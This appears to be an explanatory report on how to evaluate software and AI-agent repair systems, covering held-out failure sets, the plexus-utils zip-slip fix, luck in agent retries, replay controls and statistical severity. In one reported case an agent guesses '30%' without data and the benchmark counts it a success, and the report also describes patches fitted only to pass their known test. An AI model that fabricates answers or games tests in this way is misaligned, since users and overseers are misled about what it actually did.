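# Held-Out Evaluation for Repair Systems: Regression Suites, Same-Mechanism Suites and Novel-Failure Sets

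## What repair and recovery are, and what a test of them has to show

A repair system, or repairer, fixes software after a failure. It can be a programmer, a program, a language model, or a controller that monitors a running process. Automatic repairers date back to at least the mid-1990s, when Stumptner and Wotawa proposed a way to repair programs in a toy language against a set of test cases. The field grew after 2009 with GenProg, a University of Virginia system that deletes, adds and swaps pieces of C code in search of a version that passes the tests. Many repairers are now language models, and the software being repaired may be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks.

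*Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of the field, divides repair methods into two families. Behavioural repair changes a program's code, while state repair changes the program's state as it runs, for instance by restarting it from a saved checkpoint. Researchers use a dozen words for these methods, including fixing, healing, patching and vaccination. This report uses two, which correspond roughly to the two families. A *repair* is a lasting change to a system, meant to stop a failure from happening again. A *recovery* gets a system from a failed state back to its original goal within the same run. An agent that loses its database connection halfway through a job recovers if it reconnects and finishes. But the agent hasn't changed, so it may fail the next time the connection drops. Adding a rule to its code for handling dropped connections would be a repair. An individual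 repair is called a *patch*, whether it changes code, a model's weights, its training data, or an agent's instructions and tools.

Engineers who work on dependable systems separate the fault (the root cause, such as a wrong line of code) from the error (the bad internal state that follows) and the failure (the unacceptable behaviour that someone observes). For testing repairs, the most important distinction is between a case and its cause. A *known case* is one recorded failure that the repairer could see while making the repair, such as a crash on a particular input. A *failure mechanism* is the underlying cause, and one mechanism can produce any number of cases. For example, code that divides by the length of a list will fail on every empty list, though the bug report may mention only one.

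Repair also requires a way to decide what counts as a failure. In the most common research setting, this is a test suite. The repairer receives a program with at least one failing test and has to produce a patch that makes every test pass. The failing test detects the bug, and the tests that already passed guard against new damage. The task is clear, but the same tests that guide the search for a patch are also used to judge the patch.

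### Held-out inputs and held-out failures

Machine learning's standard answer to this problem is the train/test split. Suppose someone builds a spam filter from 10,000 labelled emails. Its score on those same emails means little, because a filter that merely stored them would get full marks. So the builder trains the filter on some of the emails and scores it on the rest.

The same split works for repair. *Construction evidence*, which corresponds to the training emails, is everything the repairer or its developers used to make or choose a patch: the failing input, the visible tests, the error traces, and the scores they saw. *Held-out* cases are those that neither the repairer nor its developers see until the repair is final.

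What to hold out depends on the question, and people often run two questions together:

1. Does this patch hold up on new inputs?
2. Does this repairer cope with new failures?

To test a patch, an evaluator keeps it fixed and varies the inputs. Testing the repairer involves giving the same repairer different failures and having it write a new patch for each one. A thousand fresh inputs can test one patch thoroughly but still provide only one data point about the repairer. Similarly, a repairer that succeeds on 80 out of 100 failures has a decent record, but that record doesn't show whether a new patch is correct.

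"New failures" is also too vague, because failures come in kinds and a repairer may be good at only some of them. Monperrus (2014), in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, made this point about PAR, a repairer that fixes Java bugs with ten templates, one of which adds a check before the code uses a variable that might be empty. PAR's developers had tried it on 119 real bugs, and it fixed 27. Monperrus asked them which template had fixed which bug, but the record had been lost. A replication suggested that a few templates had produced most of the fixes.

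The comparison with GenProg also depended on the mix of bugs in the test set. Suppose PAR can handle bugs of kinds A and B, while GenProg can handle B and C. A test set that is 80% A and 20% B will make PAR look far better, and a set that is mostly C would reverse the result. Monperrus concluded that nobody could tell which tool was better without first establishing which kinds of bug each one addresses.

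We can group bugs by root cause, by symptom, or by the type of fix they need, and the three methods produce different groups. A failure mechanism, as defined above, is a grouping by root cause. Grouping by symptom would be easier because error messages are already in the logs, but identical messages can have unrelated causes. In a test set built by symptom, a failure may therefore seem familiar when only its error message has appeared before.

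### One flaw, two fixes, three test sets

One example is a flaw in plexus-utils, a library of small tools that much of the Maven build system for Java depends on. Its `Expand` class unpacks archives such as zip files. The class joined each file's name to the target directory and wrote the file to the resulting path, without rejecting names that contained `../`, which means "go up one directory". An archive with an entry called `../escape.txt` could therefore place a file outside the target directory, and an attacker who can write files anywhere can often run code. Security researchers call this flaw "zip slip", and Apache Maven's *Zip Slip Vulnerability* describes the same weakness in a sister library, plexus-archiver.

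Weimer (2013) reported the missing protection in *plexus-utils* in April 2013 and suggested that the maintainers remove the class, since it seemed to have no users left, "not even a test case". They kept it, and version 3.0.24 added a check in 2016. The check worked out each file's full path and rejected the file unless that path started with the path of the target directory.

That stops `../escape.txt` and paths that climb further. But the check compared characters. If the target directory is `/tmp/x/target`, an archive entry called `../target_EVIL/f` lands at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. That path begins with the characters `/tmp/x/target`, so the check lets the file into a neighbouring directory. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) use this flaw to motivate a repair system that attacks its own patches. They write that the 2016 fix addressed the right weakness at the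 right line of code but got the boundary wrong. The documentation for CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, instead recommends a Java function that compares whole path segments.

The gap lasted nine and a half years. openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) reproduces the second fix, dated 9 November 2025 and co-written by GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The fix resolves both paths to their canonical form and requires the file's path to begin with the directory's path *plus a separator*. This blocks access to the neighbouring directory, because `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not begin with `/tmp/x/target/`. The gap got its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in March 2026, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

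The 2016 version would have correctly passed every re-run of the reported entry for nine years, so finding the gap required a different input.

The sibling directory is a new case of the old mechanism, although one could argue that it is a new bug, a bad string comparison that the first fix introduced. The original code had no check at all, so `../target_EVIL/f` escaped from it for the same reason as `../escape.txt`. The first fix stopped only some of these escapes, and it missed the one into the sibling directory.

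The same library also has a failure with a different mechanism. Red Hat Bugzilla's *plexus-utils* listing includes a report that the code for writing XML comments never checks whether the comment contains `-->`, the marker that ends a comment. Any text after that marker falls outside the comment, and a program reading the file may treat it as live XML. No improvement to the path check would fix this. With this third case, the library provides an example for each of the three kinds of test set.

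| Test set | What it holds | Example from plexus-utils | Who may see it | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | Past failures and past successes | `../escape.txt`, plus an ordinary archive that should unpack | Everyone, including the repairer | The patch stops the recorded failure and leaves the tested behaviour intact |
| Same-mechanism suite | New cases of a mechanism seen during repair | `../target_EVIL/f` | Evaluators only, until the patch is final | The patch covers more of the mechanism than the case that prompted it |
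| Novel-failure set | Failures whose mechanisms nobody saw during repair | An XML comment containing `-->` | Evaluators only, until the repairer is final | The repairer can handle some kinds of failure that it was not built or tuned on |

For ordinary code, the novel-failure set in the last row tests the repairer rather than an existing patch. Nobody wrote the 2016 patch to fix the XML flaw, so it would be silly to mark it as a failure for not doing so. Instead, the evaluator freezes the repairer, gives it the new failure, and lets it write a new patch. Because the repairer has to see at least one failing input to write the patch, the evaluator must keep back other inputs to judge the patch with. A proper test of a code repairer therefore holds out whole failures, and then some of the inputs within each failure. A patch to a model's weights or to an agent's general instructions, however,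 can affect everything the system does, so an evaluator can reasonably run it unchanged on novel failures.

The same-mechanism row can also apply to a repairer. Someone who had studied the plexus-utils flaw and then had to fix plexus-archiver would face a new failure with a familiar mechanism. Fixing it would be evidence that they can do more than produce one good patch, but it would not show how well they would handle the XML comments.

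A case's place in the table can also change over time. The sibling directory would have been a held-out case for the 2016 fix if anyone had thought of it. By the end of 2025 it was construction evidence. The second fix came with four new tests: a climb to a parent directory, an absolute path, a sibling with a similar name, and a normal archive that should unpack. The 2016 code already handles all of these correctly except the sibling, so only that test distinguishes the two fixes. All four now belong in the regression suite, and testing how well the 2025 fix generalises will require new cases.

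How finely to divide mechanisms is partly a choice. If the description is as loose as "the code trusted text from outside", the path flaw and the XML flaw share a mechanism, and the XML case is no longer novel. A very narrow description makes even the sibling directory case a separate mechanism. Neither description is wrong, but evaluators have to choose one before seeing the results, because otherwise they can present the same score as success on either a known mechanism or a novel one.

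### What a testable claim has to name

"The flaw is fixed" is hard to test because it is unclear what would refute it. A testable claim about a repair or a recovery names the fault, the range of conditions under which the claim should hold, and the measure of success. For the 2016 patch, the claim might have been that an archive entry whose name leads outside the target directory (the fault) never causes a write outside that directory (the measure), for any entry name and any choice of target directory (the range). A tester reading that claim would probably think to try a directory with a name similar to the target's.

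The measure deserves as much attention as the rest. The parent-directory test that came with the second fix unpacks an entry called `../../evil.txt` and asserts that the extraction throws an exception and that no file called `evil.txt` has appeared in the test's working directory. But the entry climbs two levels, so the escaped file would land one directory above the place where the test looks. The second assertion would hold even if the attack had succeeded, so only the exception check can detect the attack.

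Recovery claims need more detail, because a system can recover in several senses. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks for the fault to be injected, the state or outside effect that must survive it, how the run should continue, and the measurements that decide whether the recovery was acceptable. In one worked example, an agent creates support tickets. If the worker process is killed while creating a ticket, the system should resume the run without creating a second ticket, reach the same state as an undisturbed run, and return to a stated speed. The tester actually performs the undisturbed run, with the same workload and settings but no fault, to provide a baseline.

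Small choices about when to stop the clock and which conditions to test can change the result considerably. A clock that starts when a process dies and stops when its replacement starts measures how quickly the system launches processes, but the replacement may still have a backlog to clear or may be creating duplicate tickets. In one of Jarmak's demonstrations, a system passed all 13 checks after a kill, and Jarmak claims only that it recovered from one kill, at one point, in one configuration. Jarmak also cites experiments by Vogel and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly injected failures into three data-processing systems and found that the effect of a failure changed from one injection to the next. A test that stopped after the first successful restart would not have shown this variation.

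Published measurements of recovery are scarce for the agents people use. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) surveyed 50 agent harnesses and runtimes in November 2026. (A harness is the instructions, tools, memory and control code around a language model that make it an agent.) Twelve were research systems. Nearly all of the other 38 documented ways to resume, retry, undo or ask for approval, but the projects seldom published measurements of how well their recovery works.

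The public record is mostly complaints. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in a real run. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. In one report, a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. These numbers are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people file when something has broken.

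## Telling a repair from a lucky second attempt

Without the check, the path flaw in plexus-utils always lets `../escape.txt` land outside the target directory, so one run before the patch and one run after it show whether the patch stopped that failure. Language-model agents are less consistent. An agent can fail a task and pass it on the next attempt even when nobody has changed anything. Someone who applied a repair between the two attempts will probably credit it for the pass, even if it had no effect.

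*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs, using 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that judge each fix. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero didn't remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model introduce small differences.

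### Why failures improve by themselves

Suppose an agent passes a task 30% of the time and has just failed it. If tries are independent, the agent will fail all of the next three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and pass at least one about 66% of the time. A repairer that had three attempts and did nothing useful would therefore appear to fix about two-thirds of such failures.

This is a case of regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves, and short parents have taller ones. Doctors have to allow for it in drug trials because, as *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains, people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many will soon feel better even if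 the treatment is useless. Debugging involves the same selection, because people only try to repair runs that failed.

The average pass rate is not enough to predict how many failures will pass on a retry. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with an average pass rate of 30%. If each task has a 30% chance of passing, about 66% of the first-run failures will pass within three more tries. But if half the tasks are impossible for the agent and it passes the other half 60% of the time, the first run produces about 70 failures, 50 of them on impossible tasks, and only about 27% of the 70 will pass within three more tries. Real agents seem closer to the second case. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply that about 28% of the first-run failures would pass within four more tries, compared with 81% if all the issues were equally hard.

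Evaluators can require a task to fail several times before they count it, but this removes only some of the luck, because a task that passes 5% of the time still has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes 83 tasks that a small coding agent failed in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of these tasks, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs, and the paper attributes these successes to the rate at which the agent would have solved the tasks without any change. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for repeated failures in an agent that passed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, and found only three tasks that it failed at least twice in three attempts. When they restarted the failed runs just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and changed nothing,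 the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time on the three tasks.

### Repair or resample?

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether repair methods for multi-agent systems fix failures or merely give the system another attempt. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents divide up a task and pass messages to each other. Luan and colleagues ran the same 200 web tasks on each of three such systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, all using the same model at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

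For each failure, three people independently marked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error, and labelled it with one or more of four symptoms: violating a constraint in the task, repeating steps without progress, carrying on past an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with a plan or a result. A fourth person then made the final decision. All three annotators chose the same step in 73.88% of cases. For the main symptom, their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least on whether an agent was repeating itself (0.37). Agreeing on the mechanism behind a failure is a further difficulty, because these labels describe only symptoms.

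Luan and colleagues then tried to reproduce each failure. Restarting the task produced the same failure in only 67.97% of attempts. Reruns rarely passed in the next experiment, so most of the other attempts must have failed in some other way. Someone who tests a repair by rerunning the task may therefore never encounter the failure that the repair was meant to fix.

Replay raised the figure to 80.78%. It works as follows:

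1. During the original run, added code records every request to the model or to a tool, along with the answer and its place in the sequence.
2. The evaluator restarts the system on the same task, from the same starting state.
3. Each time the system makes a request, the replay tool compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the tool returns the old answer and doesn't contact the model. If they differ, the replay stops.
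4. The system's own code processes the old answers, which brings it back to where it stood just before the chosen step.
5. At that step the evaluator adds the repair instruction and sends the request to the live model. Everything from there on is new.

The two runs are identical up to the intervention, so earlier luck can't explain a different ending, but later luck still can. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request because it came too soon after others, although it had answered the same request the first time. Replay also helped less when the failure came early. In the 71% of cases with only two or three steps to hold fixed, the gain over a plain rerun was about 10 percentage points, compared with 26 points when there were nine or more. Replay handles changes to the outside world poorly, because returning an old "saved successfully" message doesn't save anything.

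Luan and colleagues used this tool to compare six ways of turning the 536 failures into successes. They call all six methods "repairs", though none makes a lasting change to the agent.

| Method | Attempts | What the system received | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Up to 3 | The task again | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | Up to 3 | Its old answer and a request to reflect on it | 4.29% |
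| Critic | Up to 3 | Its old answer and generic criticism | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step | 1 | A generic request to recheck the step | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step | 1 | The same generic request | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious step | 1 | The symptoms found there and a request to address them | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again. Intervening at a step that a set of rules and a language model together picked out as suspicious rescued 108 runs. Using the same replay machinery at random steps rescued 20, so replaying alone doesn't explain the gain. Luan and colleagues varied the choice of step and the more specific instruction together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

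The threefold lead over full reruns probably overstates the single intervention's advantage. The single intervention used 1,328 calls to the model's interface, against 1,021 for the reruns, so its lead in successes per call is a little over twofold. Luan and colleagues also asked the rerun agents for only a final answer and a short note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from fetching that evidence.

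One rerun passed even though the system lacked the data to answer. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the web pages the system had retrieved didn't contain this information. After self-reflection and after criticism, the system replied that it couldn't determine the rate. In the plain rerun, it answered 30% and said this came from general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted that answer, so the rerun counted as a repair.

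A first success can also be luck. Luan and colleagues repeated the tasks from 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

### Controls for luck

The most basic control is to rerun the agent without the repair, from the point where the repair would start. Canale and Soulis do this with agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run, chooses one step and replaces the action there, and the original agent then continues from that point five times. Canale and Soulis also replay the agent's own action at the same step five times, and subtract that success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

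The unchanged restart used as a control must begin at the same step as the repair, because the chance of a lucky finish varies along the run. The 62 failures in their test succeeded only 3.5% of the time when restarted unchanged just before the first irreversible action. Unchanged restarts from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one late-delivery case, the agent's own action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. One model's replacement action at step 42 succeeded in none of five, so it did worse than the agent's original action. Real rescues are possible, since the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over unchanged restarts from the same step. Luan and colleagues did not run unchanged replays from their suspicious steps, so some of their 108 rescues may have been due to the restart.

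Without this control, repairs with very different effects can look alike. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, corrected individual mistakes in failed multi-agent runs and let the systems continue. After the corrections, the MetaGPT system succeeded in 47.2% of its failed runs on multiple-choice exam questions, and the MathChat system succeeded in 49.4% of its failed runs on school maths problems. With the mistakes left in, the figures were 1.0% and 42.1%. The corrections accounted for nearly all of MetaGPT's successes and possibly none of MathChat's, where the difference was within the noise.

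A fair comparison also gives both methods the same number of attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) found that models correcting their own programs did not always do better than models drawing the same number of fresh samples. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 56.6% of a set of short Python tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each including the failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With the same number of retries but only the original question, it reached 74.9%.

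Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same one again. The loss shrank as models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the methods roughly tied. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), self-repair matched or beat fresh sampling for the three stronger of four models, and used fewer tokens for all four. So an equal budget doesn't always favour the plain retry. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave several methods the same first failure and the same number of further tries at computer tasks. In one setting, retrying with no memory of the failure recovered 76 of 157 tasks and their own method recovered 118, so the net gain attributable to their method was 42 tasks.

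A *sham repair* copies the form of a repair without its content, like a placebo. Verma used one too, showing the model its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model again scored 68.8%, so the test output had added no measurable benefit. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried shams on a simulated robot arm. When the arm stalled, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then handed back control. On a task with a hammer and a block, 63.5% of the failed runs succeeded with this help, but 43.2% also succeeded on a plain rerun. Pausing the arm or making it perform a fixed movement changed the overall success rate by less than two points, so interruption alone wasn't enough. However, a simple script that moved the arm back to an earlier position did about as well as the neural network, so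 the intervention helped but Sheng and colleagues detected no benefit from the learning. On three other tasks, they found no clear gain from either method.

For a lasting repair, the evaluator can also remove the repair and see whether the failure returns. Programmers have long done this. *David A. Wheeler's Review of Debugging by David J. Agans* lists Agans's debugging rules, which include checking that "it's really your fix that fixed it", and UNSW's *If You Didn't Fix It, It Ain't Fixed* recommends removing the fix to check that the bug comes back. The software-testing site Satisfice calls this the "dead bee heuristic". Someone with a bee in the living room wants to see it fly out of the window or lie dead on the floor, and isn't reassured if it disappears without explanation.

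Running an agent once before a repair and once after proves little, because the agent may pass the second time by chance. Five passes in a row after the repair are strong evidence if the task used to pass 30% of the time, since that streak would occur by chance in only about one in 400 sets of five runs. The same streak is weak evidence if the task used to pass 80% of the time, because it would occur by chance in about a third of sets.

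Another useful check is whether the repair ran at all. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) accept a change to an agent's harness only if the records show that it took effect. In one of their examples, the advice the agent needed was already on a stored card, but the settings kept that card out of the model's input, so improving the card's wording could not have caused a later success.

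### When a retry is good enough

For a one-off job, it often doesn't matter whether a success came from a repair or a lucky second attempt. Relying on retries requires a reliable way to detect failure, a way to start again without leftovers from the last attempt, and attempts that use few enough resources to repeat. A coding agent with trustworthy tests can meet all three conditions, and Bjarnason and colleagues treat retries as a legitimate way to benefit from randomness. Sheng and colleagues calculate that if their robot could detect its failures and reset the scene, plain retries would raise its success rate by about 19.9 points, roughly as much as their best corrections. They advise anyone with such a robot to compare against retries first.

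The reply is weaker when one of those conditions is missing. Someone asking about snow in Chicago has no answer key, so they can't tell that the benchmark would accept the guess and reject the admissions of ignorance. An agent that has already issued a refund may issue it again.

A successful retry also doesn't support a claim of repair, because that is a claim about future runs. If an agent passes a task 30% of the time both before and after the patch, 70% of first attempts will still fail, and users will keep paying for retries. Even a user who cares only about success needs the no-repair comparison to decide whether repair is worth paying for. With Verma's 1.5-billion-parameter model, asking again solved more tasks than sending back the test output and used about half as many tokens.

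## Why fixing one known case many times is not evidence of general recovery

Suppose an agent abandons its job whenever it loses its database connection. A developer adds a rule telling it to reconnect, uses an unrepaired control to confirm that the rule makes the difference, and then cuts the connection at the same point in the same job fifty times. The agent finishes every time. Luck can't explain that record, and the developer can fairly call the repair reliable. It's tempting to go further and say that the agent can now recover from failures in general, but the fifty passes don't support that. The argument has three premises:

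1. A narrow fix and a general ability both predict success on the known case.
2. Repeats of the known case share its failure mechanism, so they measure how reliable the repair is on that mechanism, and not how many other mechanisms the agent can handle.
3. The developer kept this repair because it passed the known case, so it would have passed whether it was narrow or general.

### What fifty passes do to the odds

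The repaired agent might handle dropped connections and little else (the narrow hypothesis), or it might handle most failures, including those with mechanisms it has never encountered (the general hypothesis). By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds of the general hypothesis against the narrow one by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the general hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the narrow one is true.

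Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing the known case whether or not it has a general ability to recover. Each pass then multiplies the odds that it has this ability by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against general ability should still be at 4 to 1 against after fifty passes.

Now suppose the agent meets a full disk for the first time. Under the general hypothesis, it has a 90% chance of recovering, and under the narrow hypothesis, 10%. A single pass multiplies the odds of general ability by 9, from 4 to 1 against to 9 to 4 in favour, a probability of about 69%. A single failure would divide the odds by 9, to 36 to 1 against. If the agent then passes on another unseen mechanism, the probability of general ability rises to about 95%. Filling the disk again would not have the same effect, because an agent that has recovered from a full disk once will probably do so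 again under either hypothesis.

The equal 95% figures are an assumption, and small departures from it compound over repeated passes. If a general ability gave a 97% chance of passing the known case and a narrow fix gave 95%, fifty independent passes would multiply the odds in favor of general ability by about 2.8. But the narrow fix could easily have the higher pass rate, since the surest way to pass one test is to hard-code the answer. A patch for plexus-utils that rejected only the exact name `../escape.txt` would pass the reported case every time. If narrow fixes passed the known case 99% of the time and general ones 95%, fifty passes would divide the odds in favor of general ability by about eight. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of repair is more dependable on the known case can't tell whether a perfect record favors general ability or a narrow fix.

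The 10% figure also needs to be checked by running the unrepaired agent on the new failure. If that agent already gets past a full disk 30% of the time, a narrow fix would presumably leave that rate unchanged, and the likelihood ratio would be 3 instead of 9.

### How much a repeated trial is worth

Survey researchers have long had to account for repeated observations that aren't independent. A hundred pupils from one school provide less information about a country's pupils than one pupil from each of a hundred schools, because pupils at the same school tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same correction to tests of language models.

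For repairs, let *k* be the number of failure mechanisms tested, *m* the number of trials of each, and *r* the correlation between trials that share a mechanism. If *r* is 0, two trials of the same mechanism agree no more often than trials of different ones. If *r* is 1, every trial of a mechanism has the same result. The effective sample size is

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Let *v* be the variance of a single trial. The average of *m* correlated trials has variance v(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, and averaging over *k* independent mechanisms divides this by *k*. The average of *n* independent trials has variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

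When the correlation *r* between trials of the same mechanism is 0.8, 100 trials of one case provide as much information as about 1.25 independent trials (100/80.2). If the 100 trials are spread over 20 mechanisms, with five trials each, they provide as much information as about 24 independent trials.

| How the evaluator divides 100 trials | Worth if r = 0.8 | Worth if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mechanism, 100 trials | 1.25 | 3.3 |
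| 5 mechanisms, 20 trials each | 6.2 | 14.9 |
| 20 mechanisms, 5 trials each | 23.8 | 45.5 |
| 50 mechanisms, 2 trials each | 55.6 | 76.9 |
| 100 mechanisms, 1 trial each | 100 | 100 |

As the number of trials per mechanism grows, the effective sample size *n* approaches *k*/*r*, where *k* is the number of mechanisms and *r* is the correlation between outcomes of trials on the same mechanism. For one mechanism and an *r* of 0.8, that limit is 1.25, so running more trials on that mechanism adds almost no evidence of general recovery.

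These figures apply only to estimates of the average success rate across many mechanisms. If the developer wants to know how often the agent recovers from this particular dropped connection, and the runs vary independently, 100 trials count as 100 independent samples. The mistake is to use that same sample size when estimating how well the agent recovers across different mechanisms.

An evaluator who has tested only one mechanism can't measure *r*, because that requires comparing agreement within mechanisms with agreement between them. The 0.8 here is illustrative, but researchers have found similar values when asking language models the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten judgements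 were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated combination, doubling the judgements to 20 would raise the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89. An agent recovering from a live failure probably varies more than a model rereading the same text, so *r* may be lower for repairs. But even at 0.3, 100 trials of one mechanism are worth only about three independent ones.

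Ignoring the correlation can make results look far more precise than they are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times per model. At temperature zero the repeats barely differed. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30), so the paper analysed the results by scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment for reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If the answers within each passage are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as a single observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this adjustment can be unreliable on small test sets.

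A report of successes also has to specify what it is counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts the problem appeared in about half of the responses. But Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what matters to users. Similarly, "328 successful recoveries" could refer to 328 mechanisms, 328 cases or 328 runs of one case, which are very different achievements.

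Mechanisms can also be correlated. If an evaluator generates twenty failures from one template and changes only the tool names, the set may contain closer to one mechanism than twenty.

### Choosing a repair because it passed

A repairer like GenProg discards every patch that fails the known case. If the case gives the same result every time, any patch GenProg delivers will pass it, whether the patch is narrow or general. Even the first pass after delivery therefore doesn't show that the patch is general. Researchers call it *test overfitting* when a patch passes the tests used to make it but fails independent tests of the same requirement.

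The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a general account of why such passes are poor evidence. In *Severe Testing* (2019), she argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted the claim had it been false. The idea builds on Karl Popper's view that scientists should sincerely try to refute their theories. But *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) argues that sincere effort isn't enough, because the test must be capable of finding the flaw. The fifty repeats can't expose a narrow fix, even if the developer works hard on them and sincerely hopes to catch a problem.

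Mayo and Aris Spanos give a more formal definition, which *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* reproduces and criticises. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it, and if the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well had the hypothesis been false. The fifty passes meet the first condition, since they agree with the claim that the agent can recover from failures in general, but they don't meet the second.

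Fifty passes in a row on the known case don't help distinguish a general ability from a narrow fix. An agent with a narrow fix and a 95% success rate has only about an 8% chance of passing all fifty trials, but so does an agent with a general ability and the same success rate. A failure would therefore count against the repair's reliability without favouring either hypothesis. A single trial on the full disk is a better test of general ability, because an agent with a narrow fix would fail it 90% of the time.

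Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) calls the weaker kind of test "Bad Evidence, No Test". A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that its account combines a weak principle with a strong one. Under the weak principle, a claim gains no support from a procedure that was unlikely to find it false. The strong principle adds that a claim gains support by surviving a procedure that probably would have exposed its flaws.

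Severity and likelihood ratios rest on different views of evidence. Mayo (2025) responds to critics who appeal to the Likelihood Principle, which holds that data bear on hypotheses only through the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, so results the test could have produced but didn't are irrelevant. The disagreement matters when two patches have the same test record, but one was the repairer's first attempt and the other was the first of a thousand random candidates to pass. For a severe tester, the long search weakens the evidence because it would probably have found a passing patch whether or not a general repair was possible. Someone who follows the Likelihood Principle could reach a similar conclusion by assigning the second patch lower prior odds of being general. On either view, fifty more passes on the known case can't settle whether the patch is general.

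### Airline pilots and rehearsed emergencies

Airline pilots are a useful human comparison because they practise a small number of emergencies over and over. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The three emergencies were an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off, as listed in *A Narrative Review of the Interconnection Between Pilot Acute Stress, Startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). The pilots faced them as they had practised them, and also in unfamiliar circumstances and without the usual warning.

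*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to the rehearsed version of every emergency. On the unfamiliar versions, they took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to standard drills, in which pilots know what's coming and so practise the response without practising how to recognise the emergency in its many forms. A developer who tests a repair system by always cutting the same connection at the same point in a job has a similar problem, because a rule tied to that point would pass the test.

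The study doesn't show how pilots would handle a failure they had never trained for. The unannounced failures, such as an engine failure, were new cases of familiar mechanisms. If perfect scores on rehearsed cases don't carry over to new cases of the same mechanisms, they are even weaker evidence about novel mechanisms.

It is also unclear why the pilots did worse. They may not have recognised the emergency, or surprise may have made it harder to use skills they had. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, note that Casner and colleagues didn't report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's group ran a more controlled experiment with 20 airline pilots, who first practised recovering from several stalls and repeated the last one until they got it right, usually after two or three tries.

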